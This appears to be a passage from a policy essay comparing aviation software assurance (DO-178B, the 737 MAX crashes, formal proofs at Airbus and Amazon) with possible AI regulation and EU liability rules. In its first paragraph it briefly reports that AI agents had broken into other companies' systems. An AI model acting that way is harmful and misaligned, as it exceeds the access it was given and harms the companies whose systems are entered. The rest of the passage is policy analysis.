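In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 American experts rated 11 kinds of law and policy over three rounds. They considered mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising. They preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, though they weren't very optimistic about any of the options. The low ratings are weaker evidence against mandatory audits than they may seem, because they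 covered feasibility as well as desirability. Some experts may have thought that audits would work but that Congress would never require them. The experts also answered in January and February 2025, well before AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

### Whether required effort buys safety or paperwork

Aviation has the best record. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that since the DO-178B standard came out in 1992, nobody had died because software failed to implement its requirements correctly. The standard isn't the only reason, because aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots, but the record suggests that the work it requires is more than paperwork.

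The record covers only software that failed to meet its requirements. Moy and Ledinot add that errors in aircraft already in service tend to be in the requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 346 people. The program did what Boeing had designed it to do, but the design let it act on readings from a single faulty sensor. A proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

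Required evidence is most useful when it could be unfavourable to the company. The check on Boeing's collision-avoidance network was useful because it could find a dangerous manoeuvre, and it did find one. A safety framework that a developer writes for itself, or a form on which a company reports whether it has a risk-management process, is much less likely to produce an unwelcome result. Regulators could judge their rules by counting how often the evidence leads a company to change, delay or abandon a product.

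Requirements can also go out of date and keep firms from using better methods. DO-178B's focus on tests made it harder for aircraft makers to benefit from proofs, and correcting this took until 2011. An AI law that specified today's benchmarks in detail could have the same effect much sooner. A better law would specify the claim developers must support and let them choose between tests and proofs, as DO-333 partly does.

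Some of the effort goes into producing evidence more cheaply. Collins Aerospace (2019) reports that one automated tool saved $1.5 million on a single aircraft programme. That saving doesn't by itself make the aircraft safer, so spending on compliance is a poor measure of how much assurance a firm has.

### Rules or simpler specifications

Aircraft makers may prove more about their software than chatbot makers do because regulators demand more evidence, or because it is easier to specify what aircraft software should do. Aircraft and chatbots differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Comparing cases that differ in only one respect can help.

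| | Property easy to state | Property hard to state |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators demand strong evidence | Airbus proves units of flight software | Developers keep vision networks out of the most critical jobs |
| Regulators demand little or no evidence | Amazon proves properties of its permission engine | Chatbot developers test and monitor |

In this table, companies prove properties that are easy to state, with or without a regulator. Huisman and colleagues make a similar observation about Facebook, which has no safety-critical software but uses formal tools because its failures are expensive. When a property is hard to state, even aviation's strict rules haven't led to a proof. Proof therefore seems to require a clear specification but not a rule.

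But a clear specification isn't enough to make a firm prove its software correct. The retailer's permission check is as easy to specify as many functions on an aircraft, yet a typical online shop wouldn't prove it correct. Amazon proves its own because it can spread the cost over so many decisions, and Airbus can use proofs to save money on tests it would otherwise have to run. A small firm has neither reason, so a rule could make a real difference to whether software like this is verified. For the chatbot's general behaviour, a rule could lead to more tests or keep the product off the market, but it couldn't lead to a proof, because nobody knows how to state what would have to be proved.

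Following similar products as the rules change would give better evidence, and the EU's new liability rules make this possible. They cover the destruction of a consumer's files, and a relevant property, "the agent never deletes anything outside the folder the user chose", is easy to specify. Researchers could compare agents on sale in the EU with similar agents sold only in the United States, counting how many makers in each group have proved such a property before December 9, 2026 and again a few years later. Proofs will probably get cheaper for both groups, so an increase in the EU alone, or a much larger one there, would suggest that liability made the difference. If both groups increase by about the same amount, the lower cost of proofs is the better explanation.
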